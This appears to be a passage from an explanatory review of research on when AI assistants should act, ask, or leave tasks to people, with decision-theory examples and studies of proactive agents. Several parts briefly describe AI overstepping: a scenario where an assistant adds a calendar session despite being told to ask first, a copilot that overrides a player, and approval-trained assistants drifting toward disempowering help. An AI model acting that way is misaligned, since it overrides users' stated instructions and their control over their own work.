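Ordinary mistakes make it hard to infer what people want from their choices, even if nobody consistently does the opposite of what they want. We might rule out that extreme case by assuming that others are roughly like ourselves, which seems to work well enough for understanding friends. But people are often wrong about how much they will enjoy a task, so the woman may make the same choice to hand over the speech whether she hates writing or wrongly expects to hate it. An assistant will conclude that she hates writing if it assumes people predict their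 own enjoyment well, and will be less sure if it assumes they predict it badly.

A chess experiment shows that a person can have many reasons for a single visible choice. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players play with an AI teammate. On each turn, the player either chose the type of piece and left the move to the AI, or let the AI choose the piece and made the move themselves.

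In interviews afterwards, some players said they had let the AI choose the piece because they faced too many options, and one because he was short of time. Another wanted to test whether the AI would notice a piece in danger. Time pressure also led one player to choose the piece himself, because the AI could then move faster. Someone watching the board would have seen who chose the piece but not why. An unusually easy task may likewise be a test, so an assistant would be wrong to conclude from it that the user wants to delegate such tasks from now on.

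### When easy delegation becomes evidence

One useful assumption about error is that people choose worse on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too and goes home wishing they had eaten less, so the host made things worse by inferring what the guest wanted from what they ate.

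Kleinberg and his coauthors are mainly concerned with online media. Newswise's *Preventing Scrollers Remorse* links the conflict to two ways of deciding, one fast and almost automatic, the other slower and more considered. Platforms that watch what people do and supply more of it may be following the fast one. The same could easily happen with delegation. Tapping "accept" on a ready-made email takes no thought, while deciding to answer an old friend in one's own words usually takes some. Speed isn't a perfect guide, though, since someone may also reject a good draft in a moment of irritation.

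The easier an assistant makes it to accept a draft, the less it learns from each acceptance. If 90 percent of people who want their emails written for them would accept a given draft, and 60 percent of people who would rather write their own would also accept it, each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, ten acceptances in a row would make the assistant 98 percent confident that someone wants their emails written for them.

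Now suppose the company puts the draft in the reply box, where one tap sends it, and 80 percent of the people who would rather write their own start accepting it. The true ratio drops to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and ten acceptances justify only 76 percent confidence. Even that is too high if all ten come from the same habit, because they aren't independent evidence. If the assistant keeps using the old ratio, it will offer more drafts and collect more acceptances, and its confidence will rise further.

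Shao, Bian and colleagues worried that if Coco learned only from people's reactions to its offers, it would make fewer offers and so have less to learn from. They therefore had it also search its records for help it should have offered, looking for signs such as a user repeating the same operation, getting stuck or later turning to an AI system.

This corrects one bias but risks introducing another. A photographer who spends an evening retouching portraits one at a time is repeating the same operation, but may enjoy doing it. The researchers acknowledge that these signs show possible openings for help rather than confirmed wishes, and they expect the user's later reactions to correct mistakes. But the user could readily accept one offer after another, and those acceptances might not reveal which tasks the user would rather have kept.

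### What people do when they can choose

In the Claude study, the person led in 72 percent of conversations and the AI worked largely alone in only 18 percent. This doesn't establish that people mostly want to stay in charge, because some tasks leave them no choice. The AI worked largely alone in 59 percent of conversations about making slide decks but in only 4 percent of those about fixing household electronics. A chatbot can make the slides but can't unplug a router, so a person fixing one has to do much of the work whether they enjoy it or not.

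The figures also depend on how accurately a language model labeled the conversations. For each question, the researchers compared its labels with their own on ten sample conversations, and at first the labels matched 56 percent of the time. They then revised the instructions until the model labeled every sample correctly. Because they tuned the instructions to those samples, this is weak evidence of accuracy on the other conversations. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, where people probably hand over more control. Still, people kept very different amounts of control within almost every type of task, so the task alone was a poor guide to how much they would hand over.

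*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by letting people choose between doing a task and delegating it. The researchers gave 73 students 16 small jobs on a website, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary buttons and forms. A second group could also ask a chat assistant to do the job. The researchers told a third group to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

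Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. The type of job made no significant difference, and students were no more reluctant to let the assistant delete something than change something. Some students hardly used it even when told to rely on it.

This supports giving a person's own record more weight than the type of task. In the national survey, too, differences between people explained far more about AI use than differences between tasks. But each student took part in only one session, so some of what looks like a lasting trait could be a passing mood. Dizon and colleagues also did not ask about trust or preference, and few students can have wanted to keep the jobs, since the researchers had made them up.

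### Predicting when someone wants help

Other researchers have tested whether AI systems can tell from a screen when someone wants help. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by students. They gave models the previous five minutes of activity and asked them to predict whether the person was about to turn to an AI system. Yang and colleagues recorded 54 novices thinking aloud while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel. They gave models the video without the sound, then used what the novices had said to help judge the models' answers.

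The table gives the best results from these tests, from the chess experiment and from a week-long trial of Coco. Coco's F1 score combines the share of its offers that people welcomed with the share of wanted help that it offered. The chess score measures how well the model identified the turns when players switched roles. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Study | What the system had to predict | Best result | For comparison |
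|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Whether someone is about to turn to an AI system | 64.4% correct, or 74.0% after training | About 50% by always answering yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a novice needs help | 69.8% correct | 66% by always answering yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Which of four kinds of help they need | 55.0% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Yang and colleagues | Which of nine states they are in, such as exploring or frustrated | 44.6% correct | 11% by guessing |
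| Nargund and colleagues | Whether a chess player will switch roles | 0.56 | 0.39 by guessing |
| Shao, Bian and colleagues | When to offer help | F1 of 0.515 after a week | 0.199 at the start |

The result for detecting whether a novice needs help is hardly better than assuming that everyone does. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually right when it flagged someone as needing help, but it flagged only 9 percent of the people who did. In the test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini caught 96 percent of the moments when people turned to AI, but only because it answered yes almost every time, so an assistant that behaved this way would interrupt constantly.

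Newer models would probably do better, since the tested systems are now well behind the best. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o what state the person was in, its accuracy at detecting a need for help rose from 50 to 88 percent. Tang and colleagues found that a small model improved more from 741 real examples than from the same number of invented ones.

A better score on these tests wouldn't show that a system knows which tasks people want to keep, because none of the tests measures that. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the right answer was yes if the person turned to AI and no if they didn't, so someone who wanted to work alone counted the same as someone who never thought of using AI. Yang and colleagues recorded whether people seemed confused or looked for help. By that standard, a beginner who can't find the right menu needs help, but they may want another five minutes to find it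 on their own.

The chess experiment comes closer, because on each turn players had to keep one part of the job and give up the other. But they could never keep both, and the model predicted only whether they would switch, not which part they wanted to keep.

Coco's trial has a similar gap. Ten people used it for a week during their normal work and rated or dismissed its suggestions. Six of them received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later in the week, so Coco learned something about when to offer help. But its F1 score was calculated from suggestions people welcomed, suggestions they rejected and help they had to request, so it gave Coco no credit for staying silent when someone wanted to be left alone.

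The researchers also tested Coco on recordings of computer tasks, with another AI model playing four kinds of user. One, the "learning-oriented" user, prefers explanations to having the work done. With the model that performed best overall, Coco's F1 score for this user was 0.39 before training and 0.39 or 0.43 afterwards, depending on the training method. For a user who likes to delegate whole subtasks, the score rose from 0.14 to more than 0.8. False alarms also became much more common.

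The learning-oriented user wanted help at only 10 of the 285 moments in the test, so that score is imprecise. But the pattern suggests that Coco mainly learned to help people who want a lot of help.

The most relevant result comes from one of the researchers, who used Coco for a week and then looked at the rules it had learned. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" in a document as an invitation to help. By the fifth, it had learned to stay silent when he was only reading. By the seventh, it distinguished between filling a gap in the text, where he welcomed help, and adding material he had already checked, which he preferred to do himself. An assistant needs to make this kind of distinction between parts of a task. But this evidence comes from one user who helped build the system, and nobody measured how often the rule was right.

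Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on the simulated daily routines of 1,000 invented people, then had it adapt to individual users from their feedback. One of the five kinds of preference it learned was how much control a person wants to keep, such as always approving purchases over $50. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more trust and satisfaction as it adapted. But someone who wants to approve purchases may still hate shopping, so a preference for control doesn't show that they want to do the task themselves.

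### The price of watching

These systems learn by observing a lot of what people do. Tang and colleagues took a screenshot every second. To protect participants, they blocked sensitive programs such as banking and medical apps, used a model to look for names and passwords, and let participants delete anything they wanted. They still warn that such records could be misused for surveillance. An employer who installed a similar assistant to save staff time would also have a detailed record of what staff did.

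Coco reduces the risk by watching and learning on the user's own computer. During the trial, the researchers received only counts of welcome suggestions, unwelcome suggestions and requests. But when Coco carries out a task, it may send some of what it remembers to a larger model in the cloud. Several participants wanted to see more of what it had learned about them. Shao, Bian and colleagues recommend letting people inspect, correct and erase those inferences, which would also help stop Coco from treating an old habit as a permanent preference.

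An assistant may not need to watch someone for long to predict what kind of help they want. In tests by Tang and colleagues, models' predictions barely improved when they were given ten minutes of activity instead of five. A longer record of a person's habits did help. The best way of organizing that record raised accuracy at predicting when people would turn to AI from 54 to 60 percent. People may reasonably disagree about whether that improvement justifies storing a history of their working life.

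Privacy filters can also skew the data toward less sensitive tasks. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done this by removing certain kinds of work. An assistant trained on the remaining data will have many examples of web searches and coding, but few of the diaries and condolence letters that people are especially likely to want to write themselves.

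## Whether to do the task, ask, or leave it to the person

Even a good estimate of what someone wants isn't enough to decide what an assistant should do. If there is an 80 percent chance that the woman wants to write her own speech, there is still a 20 percent chance that she would be delighted to get a finished one. Whether the assistant should write it also depends on how much she would gain from a right guess and lose from a wrong one.

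### Horvitz's rule

Researchers still build on a rule from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which he developed for LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

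Leave asking aside for a moment. Let g be the probability that the user wants the appointment, and u the value, or utility, of each possible outcome:

value of acting = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = g × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(wait, unwanted)

LookOut should act if the first value is higher. The two values are equal when g reaches a threshold:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of waiting wrongly)

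Suppose creating an unwanted appointment leaves a user 3 units worse off than creating none, and failing to create a wanted one leaves them 1 unit worse off than creating it. LookOut should then act only when g is above 3/4.

Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the situation. Someone deep in another task minds an interruption more, so the harm of wrongly acting might rise from 3 to 5, which would raise the threshold to 0.83. Someone in a rush is hurt more by not getting help. If that raises the harm of wrongly waiting from 1 to 3, the threshold falls to 0.5.

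The payoff from asking usually falls between those from acting and waiting. A needless question annoys people less than a needless appointment, but someone who wants the appointment would rather get it without being asked. LookOut therefore had two thresholds for g. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the higher one. Users could set the payoffs themselves, or just the thresholds.

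### The rule applied to a wedding speech

The woman has asked for help with her speech, so doing nothing isn't a sensible option. Her assistant can write a full draft, help only with the ending, or ask which she would prefer. Let p be the probability that she wants to write the speech herself, which the assistant estimates from her request and whatever else it knows about her. A high p counts against writing a full draft, unlike a high g, which counted in favor of acting.

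The payoffs below are invented.

| What the assistant does | She wants it written for her | She wants to write it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a full draft | 10 | −4 | 10 − 14p |
| Helps only with the ending | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3p |
| Asks first | 8 | 4 | 8 − 4p |

Asking costs 2 and then leads to the better action, so it is worth 10 − 2 if she wants the speech written for her and 6 − 2 if she doesn't. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the last column:

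Full draft: 10(1 − p) − 4p = 10 − 14p

Help with the ending: 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p

Asking first: 8(1 − p) + 4p = 8 − 4p

Drafting and asking are equally good when 10 − 14p = 8 − 4p, which gives p = 0.2. Asking and helping with the ending are equally good when 8 − 4p = 3 + 3p, which gives p = 5/7, or about 0.71. The assistant should write the draft if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.71, and help only with the ending if p is above 0.71.

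At p = 0.5, a draft is worth 3, help with the ending 4.5 and asking 6, so the assistant asks. At p = 0.8, a draft is worth −1.2, help with the ending 5.4 and asking 4.8, so it helps with the ending. At p = 0.3, she probably wants a full draft, but the assistant should still ask, because an unwanted draft does much more harm than a question.

Asking is best between the two thresholds, c/10 and 1 − c/7, where c is the loss from asking a question.

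| Cost of asking | Write the draft if p is below | Help only with the ending if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

If the penalty for asking a question is more than about 4.1, the assistant should never ask. It should write the draft if p is below 0.41 and help with the ending if p is above 0.41.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that clarifying questions can break a person's concentration and make an assistant feel like a burden. A question probably bothers someone little when they have just typed a request and are waiting for the reply. It bothers them more if an email program interrupts them while they are reading something else.

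The penalty for asking a question can also change the answer in a close case. In the earlier example, learning that the wedding was tomorrow lowered p from 0.8 to 0.67. If the penalty is 2, the assistant should now ask, though asking is only slightly better than helping with the ending (5.3 against 5). But she may have less patience for questions the night before a wedding, and if that raises the penalty to 3, the assistant should help with the ending without asking.

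Different tasks also need different payoffs. There was a 31 percent chance that the man stuck on his expense report wanted to finish it himself, so with the speech payoffs the assistant would ask him. But an unwanted expense report does little harm, because he can delete it. If the payoff for an unwanted report is 0 instead of −4, the lower threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the assistant should fill in the report without asking.

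### What the payoffs leave out

The −4 for an unwanted draft assumes that the draft does harm even if the woman never uses it. She may be unable to forget its jokes when she tries to think of her own, or may get discouraged because it is better than hers. If she can easily ignore it, an unwanted draft might be worth 2, and the assistant should write one whenever p is below 0.5. Two people who both want to write their own speech could differ in how easily they can ignore a draft, so the assistant needs to estimate that as well as p.

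The table also assumes the assistant acts only once. If the woman wanted a whole speech and gets only an ending, she can ask for the rest, which might make help with the ending worth 6 to her instead of 3. That help would then be worth 6 whether she wanted the whole speech or only an ending, and asking would be better only when p is below 0.5. She can't unread a full draft, which is a good reason to start small. Horvitz recommends doing less but getting it right when a user's goal is uncertain. For example, if LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week.

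Asking is more worthwhile when the answer applies to more than one task. At p = 0.8, knowing what she wants would raise the expected value from 5.4 to 6.8. That gain of 1.4 doesn't justify a question with a penalty of 2, but if the same answer applied to two tasks, the gain would be 2.8 and the assistant should ask. It therefore makes more sense to ask someone about her weekly newsletter than about a single speech. A fixed penalty of 2 is too simple, though, since the fifth question of an afternoon is more annoying than the first.

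An assistant that remembers the answer doesn't have to ask again, but the answer can go out of date. Suppose she told the assistant in January to write her thank-you notes, and each month there is a 5 percent chance that she changes her mind for good without mentioning it. The chance that she would rather write them herself is 19 percent after four months and 23 percent after five. If the payoffs are the same as for the speech, the assistant should ask again in the fifth month.

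*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether people can revise earlier directions to an AI system. It argues that being able to accept or reject an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over what the AI does. The woman may approve every thank-you note and still have no easy way to say that she wants to start writing them again.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, reduce the problem in a simulated household robot by giving recent habits more weight than old ones. If someone undoes one of the robot's moves, the robot also avoids repeating it for a while that day. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if people show that they have changed their minds, and someone who keeps accepting thank-you notes out of habit doesn't show it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that assistants check in with their users periodically, as people do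 in relationships.

The same paper found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. An assistant that learned its payoffs from approval ratings might therefore overvalue a full draft and ask too rarely.

### How to ask

A question is useful if its answer would change what the assistant does. "Would you like some help?" isn't useful, because the woman has already asked for help. "Shall I write the whole speech, or suggest a few endings?" gives her two options and is quick to answer. The assistant should also avoid making one answer embarrassing. If it asks whether she would rather write something so personal herself, she may say yes out of guilt.

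The timing of an offer matters too. Horvitz found that people preferred to spend more time on long messages before accepting help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as phone assistants on 143 tasks, with another model playing the user. An assistant could offer help too early, for example by proposing to schedule a meeting based on a new email when the simulated user had seen only the notification. The user could then set the proposal aside and go to read the email.

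The simulated user set aside 18 percent of proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and 75 percent of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. It later accepted only 30 percent of the Claude proposals it had set aside, and most of the others were still unresolved when the simulation ended. So a good proposal can fail just because it comes too early.

An assistant also has to decide what to do if it gets no answer. LookOut waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is reasonable for an appointment nobody had asked for, but disappearing would be a poor response to the woman, who did ask for help. The assistant could include two possible endings with its question, so that she has something to use even if she never replies.

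### Preparing, suggesting and executing

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, divide a proactive assistant's actions into preparing, suggesting and executing. When preparing, the assistant gathers or organizes material without showing it to the user. When suggesting, it presents its work for review, and when executing, it acts without further confirmation.

These levels describe how much control a person gives up, not how much of the work she loses. For a hotel booking, the big step is from suggesting to executing, because that is when the assistant spends her money. For the speech, most of the damage may happen earlier, when she reads a draft the assistant suggests. But the assistant could safely prepare a draft and keep it hidden while it asks whether she wants one, so that she can have it immediately if she says yes.

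In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between staying silent, giving quick help based on the current conversation, and giving fuller help that may draw on what it remembers about the user. The goal was to maximize the value of the help minus a penalty for intruding, added up over time. This applies Horvitz's trade-off to a long series of decisions. They found that many language models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

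Oh and colleagues tested whether current models choose the right level. They simulated users over seven to ten days of work and everyday life, and gave each user a preferred level for each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the preferred level 52 percent of the time, and the others 39 to 51 percent. Choosing one of the three levels at random would be right a third of the time. More reasoning didn't help much with this. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol from none to the maximum increased its score for doing useful work from 50 to 59 out of 100, but its ability to match users' preferences plateaued.

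They also asked 30 people to read scenarios about such assistants. In one, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to always ask her before adding a review session to her calendar. It asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, at a time that suits her perfectly. Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant went from respecting such a preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to respecting it.

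The participants were judging stories about other people's assistants, and they might react more mildly or more strongly to their own. But the result suggests that the payoffs for a single task leave out some of the harm a wrong move can do. An assistant that skips a check may lose the woman's trust for later tasks, even if it did the first one well.

The same people were much more willing to accept help that didn't interrupt them. They accepted correct work in only 27 percent of their responses when it competed with what they were already doing, but accepted overnight work in 98 percent, even though it needed correcting the next morning. An assistant that is unsure whether to interrupt can often prepare something now and mention it later.

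Making more proposals doesn't seem to help. In tests by Nathani and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a proposal on 13 percent of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78 percent of them. GPT-5 made a proposal on 28 percent of its turns, and the user accepted 70 percent of them. GPT-5 completed 37 percent of the tasks, compared with 42 percent for Claude. Newer models have overtaken both, so the comparison is more useful than the scores themselves.

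Household robots can create work by guessing. Patel and Chernova tested two earlier methods that had done well when researchers compared their moves with fixed records of what people did. When a simulated user could move things back, one method saved only 2 percent of the user's actions. The other created more actions than it saved, adding 1.6 for each one the user would have taken without the robot. Patel and Chernova's own method saved 18 percent.

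None of these tests gives an assistant credit for leaving a task to someone who enjoys it, so an assistant could score well on any of them while taking over everything a person likes doing. The simulated phone user accepts any plan that seems likely to achieve one of her goals. Patel and Chernova's theory allows for enjoyment, but their test counts every action as the same amount of work, so a robot gets credit for saving a man work when it sets the table, even if he likes setting it. Oh and colleagues include cases where the assistant should do nothing, but only because the need has passed or someone has already met it.

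### Helping without guessing the goal

Another line of research tries to avoid guessing what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to reach whatever goal they have. They measure this ability by empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, s is the person's current situation, A is the series of actions they take, and S′ is the situation they end up in. I is the mutual information, or how much we learn about the result from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each series of actions always leads to the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach two rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Unlocking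 two more rooms raises it to 2 bits, but unlocking a second door to a room they can already reach adds nothing.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with guessing the goal in a simulated grid, where an assistant could move heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements always succeeded when it considered only two goals and one was right. It succeeded 55 percent of the time if neither was right, and 50 percent if it considered every square, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. An assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

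In a second experiment, 20 people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time when the copilot's training included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17 percent when it didn't. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover.

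Hovering keeps a craft stable and easy to steer, but the player wants to land it. An assistant could fail the woman in the same way by offering her more and more outlines without helping her settle on one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) acknowledges this problem with the example of a family who want a child. A child will limit where they can go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having the child.

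Myers and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take rather than the most influence they could have. They prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of success, averaged over every goal the person might have. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, but real goals aren't. For example, if nine in ten people want their expense report done for them, an assistant should use that fact.

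The method scored higher than an assistant that inferred the person's goal in three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. But in one layout the goal-inferring assistant scored 39, while an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so goal inference wasn't a strong baseline. All the players were simulated.

Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that help people write code. If the next few words are easy to predict, typing them gives the writer little influence, so the assistant fills them in. If they are hard to predict, the writer is probably making a choice, so the assistant stops. To decide where to stop, the assistant multiplies the probabilities of successive words and suggests the longest passage whose probability is above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.14.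 With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant suggests three words and leaves the fourth to the writer.

In a test with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the ordinary one, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, so people may have liked it partly because it was less intrusive, whether or not it stopped at the right places. The test used only competitive programming problems, which differ a lot from everyday code and even more from speeches.

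This approach suits someone writing a speech fairly well. The assistant could finish "Good evening, everyone, and thank you all for" and stop when she has to choose a story. But people sometimes want to do predictable work themselves or hand off a choice. She may want to write the thanks to her mother herself, even if the wording is predictable, while someone planning a trip may badly want an assistant to pick the hotel.

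Empowerment measures what a person can bring about, not whether they enjoy doing it, so it misses process value. If a robot chops the Sunday cook's vegetables, she can make more dinners in less time, so her empowerment goes up even if chopping was the part she liked. Empowerment could in principle reflect the loss of a skill, since someone who can no longer cook has fewer options when the robot breaks down. But to account for that, the assistant would have to look years ahead and predict how practice affects ability, which is much harder than moving blocks around a grid.

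Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, because inferring the goal works better when there are few possible goals and the assistant knows them. An expense report fits that description. For a speech, an assistant that doesn't trust its estimate of p could start with help that is useful either way, such as a list of the stories she has mentioned, and wait for her to show what she wants.

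Giving one person more options can also take options away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the grids. The paper gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for the rest of the team to meet. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to many people, which requires deciding how to weigh one person's options against another's.

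## Who decides when enjoyment, results and an employer's wishes conflict

The woman with the wedding speech can delete her assistant's draft and write her own. An employee usually has less choice when her manager gives part of her job to an AI system, even if she enjoys the work and does it almost as well as the system does.

### What people will give up for a worker's enjoyment

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh a worker's enjoyment against the quality of the work. Eight hundred people in the United States played the part of a manager, choosing either an AI system or a human worker for each of a series of special projects. They saw how much more or less accurate the worker would be than the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 (much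 less) to 100 (much more).

In the first experiment, 200 people made 63 choices each without knowing how important the projects were. In the second, another 600 people also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. The researchers described the choices with a logistic model:

P(worker gets the project) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy gap + b₂ × enjoyment)

The accuracy gap is the worker's accuracy minus the AI's. The weights b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly accuracy and enjoyment affect the choice, and b₀ is a general leaning toward people or AI. The function σ turns the total into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent and higher totals approaching 100 percent.

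The researchers call b₁ divided by b₂ the exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. In the first experiment it was 3.46, with a confidence interval from 3.11 to 3.87. Since b₁ was 0.09, b₂ must have been about 0.026. For example, b₀ could be zero and the AI 10 points more accurate than the worker. If the worker would enjoy the project no more than their usual task, the total is −0.9 and the worker gets the project 29 percent of the time. If they would enjoy it 35 points more, the chance rises to 50 percent, and at 70 points more it is just over 70 percent.

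People were more willing to accept worse results to spare someone an unpleasant task than to let someone keep a pleasant one. When the researchers estimated the exchange rate separately for the two cases, it was 3.01 for projects the worker would like less than their usual task and 4.05 for projects they would like more. About 30 points of dislike therefore cancelled out a worker's 10-point advantage in accuracy, but it took about 40 points of enjoyment to make up for a 10-point disadvantage.

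Enjoyment also counted for less as the stakes rose. The last column of the table shows the largest AI lead that maximum enjoyment (100 points) could offset, again with b₀ at zero.

| Stakes | Points of enjoyment per point of accuracy | Largest AI lead that enjoyment could offset |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 29 points |
| Low | 2.96 | 34 points |
| Medium | 4.03 | 25 points |
| High | 6.11 | 16 points |

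People gave more weight to accuracy at medium stakes than at low stakes, and about the same weight to enjoyment. At high stakes, they gave enjoyment a third less weight than at low stakes, though it still affected their choices. They gave the extra weight to dislike at medium and high stakes, but at low stakes the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The exchange rate of 3.46 has little meaning outside the experiment because the size of a point of enjoyment is arbitrary. On a scale from −10 to 10, the same choices would have given a rate of 0.346. The comparisons between stakes, and between liking and disliking, are more informative because they use the same scale throughout.

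The participants were also not real managers, and they had nothing to lose by being kind to an imaginary worker. But the instructions removed some of a manager's selfish reasons to care about enjoyment. The accuracy figures already accounted for how hard the worker would try, and each project went to a different worker, so there was no valued employee to keep happy. The weight participants gave to enjoyment therefore probably reflects some concern for the worker, though real managers with targets to meet might show less.

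### Language models as managers

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, because companies may start using them to assign work. When the stakes were not stated, eight of the models gave enjoyment significantly less weight than people did, and five gave it significantly more. Six models also gave more weight to enjoyment than to dislike, the reverse of the human pattern.

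Most models reacted far more strongly to the stakes than people did. People's exchange rate rose by about 3.2 points between low and high stakes, while the median rise among the models was 18.1. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and five, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

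A company that lets a model assign work may therefore give a lot of influence to whoever labels the projects. If a department calls everything high stakes, some models will ignore its employees' enjoyment. However, the researchers used only one set of instructions, and a company could tell a model how much weight to give enjoyment.

In these experiments, people and models could see the worker's enjoyment on a scale. A real manager or assistant has to infer it, and uncertainty reduces its influence. Suppose an employee will either love a project (60 points) or dislike it just as much (−60 points). At the exchange rates from the first experiment, her love of the project counts for about 15 points of accuracy (60/4.05), and her dislike counts against it by about 20 points (60/3.01).

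A manager who knows an employee would love the project should let her have it unless the AI is more than 15 points better. If he is only 80 percent sure she would love it, her expected enjoyment is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20, or 8 points. If he has no idea whether she would, it is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20, or −2.5 points, so he should lean slightly toward the AI. Companies can often measure accuracy more easily than enjoyment, so even managers who care about enjoyment may end up deciding almost entirely by results. Asking employees which projects they would enjoy would solve much of this problem.

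### When the employer chooses the tool

Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) about AI systems their employers had introduced. They found that what workers needed from a system depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

Doctors used systems that flagged problems on scans or suggested diagnoses, but made the final decision themselves. They needed explanations that helped them check the system's suggestions. At banks, software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain its decisions to customers, so they needed reasons and alternatives they could pass on. In management, systems scheduled shifts or made recommendations that everyone was expected to follow. Workers needed ways to examine and challenge the system's patterns over time.

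Workers at the banks remain responsible for decisions the AI now makes, which the researchers call an accountability-authority asymmetry. The interviews were not about enjoyment, but this arrangement could easily make a job less enjoyable. For example, if a loan officer liked judging whether a small business would succeed and the software now does that, he is left with telling people they have been refused, which he may have dreaded.

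Each of the three lines of work had a different kind of system, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. Sixteen people are also too few to show how common the problem is.

Collins and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who asked in 1973 whether workplaces should deliberately sacrifice some efficiency to make work enjoyable. The case for letting the employer decide is that it pays for the results and answers to the people who depend on them. If a machine would read scans more accurately than a radiologist who enjoys reading them, the patients have a stronger claim than the radiologist. An employer can also see effects on the rest of the organization. For example, an accountant who keeps doing the invoices herself because she finds them soothing may be holding up three colleagues.

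The case for letting the worker decide is that she knows how the task feels and would bear the loss if it were automated. Suppose an AI system would save a company $10 a week on invoices, but doing them is worth $15 a week to the accountant. If she kept the invoices and took $12 a week less in pay, both she and the company would be better off than if the AI did them. But few employees ever discuss such a trade with their employer, so the company sees the $10 it would save and not the $15 she would lose. If the AI would save $200 a week, her enjoyment is no longer a good reason to keep the task, but the company could easily compensate her with money or with other work she likes.

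A sensible division is for the employer to decide what the work must achieve, and for workers to decide how to share it with an AI system when the results would be about equally good. A worker also has a strong claim to the final decision whenever she will get the blame for it. An assistant can't negotiate this division on anyone's behalf. It will usually have to work within the employer's limits, and its designers must decide what it should do when an employee objects.

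### What AI developers tell their models to do

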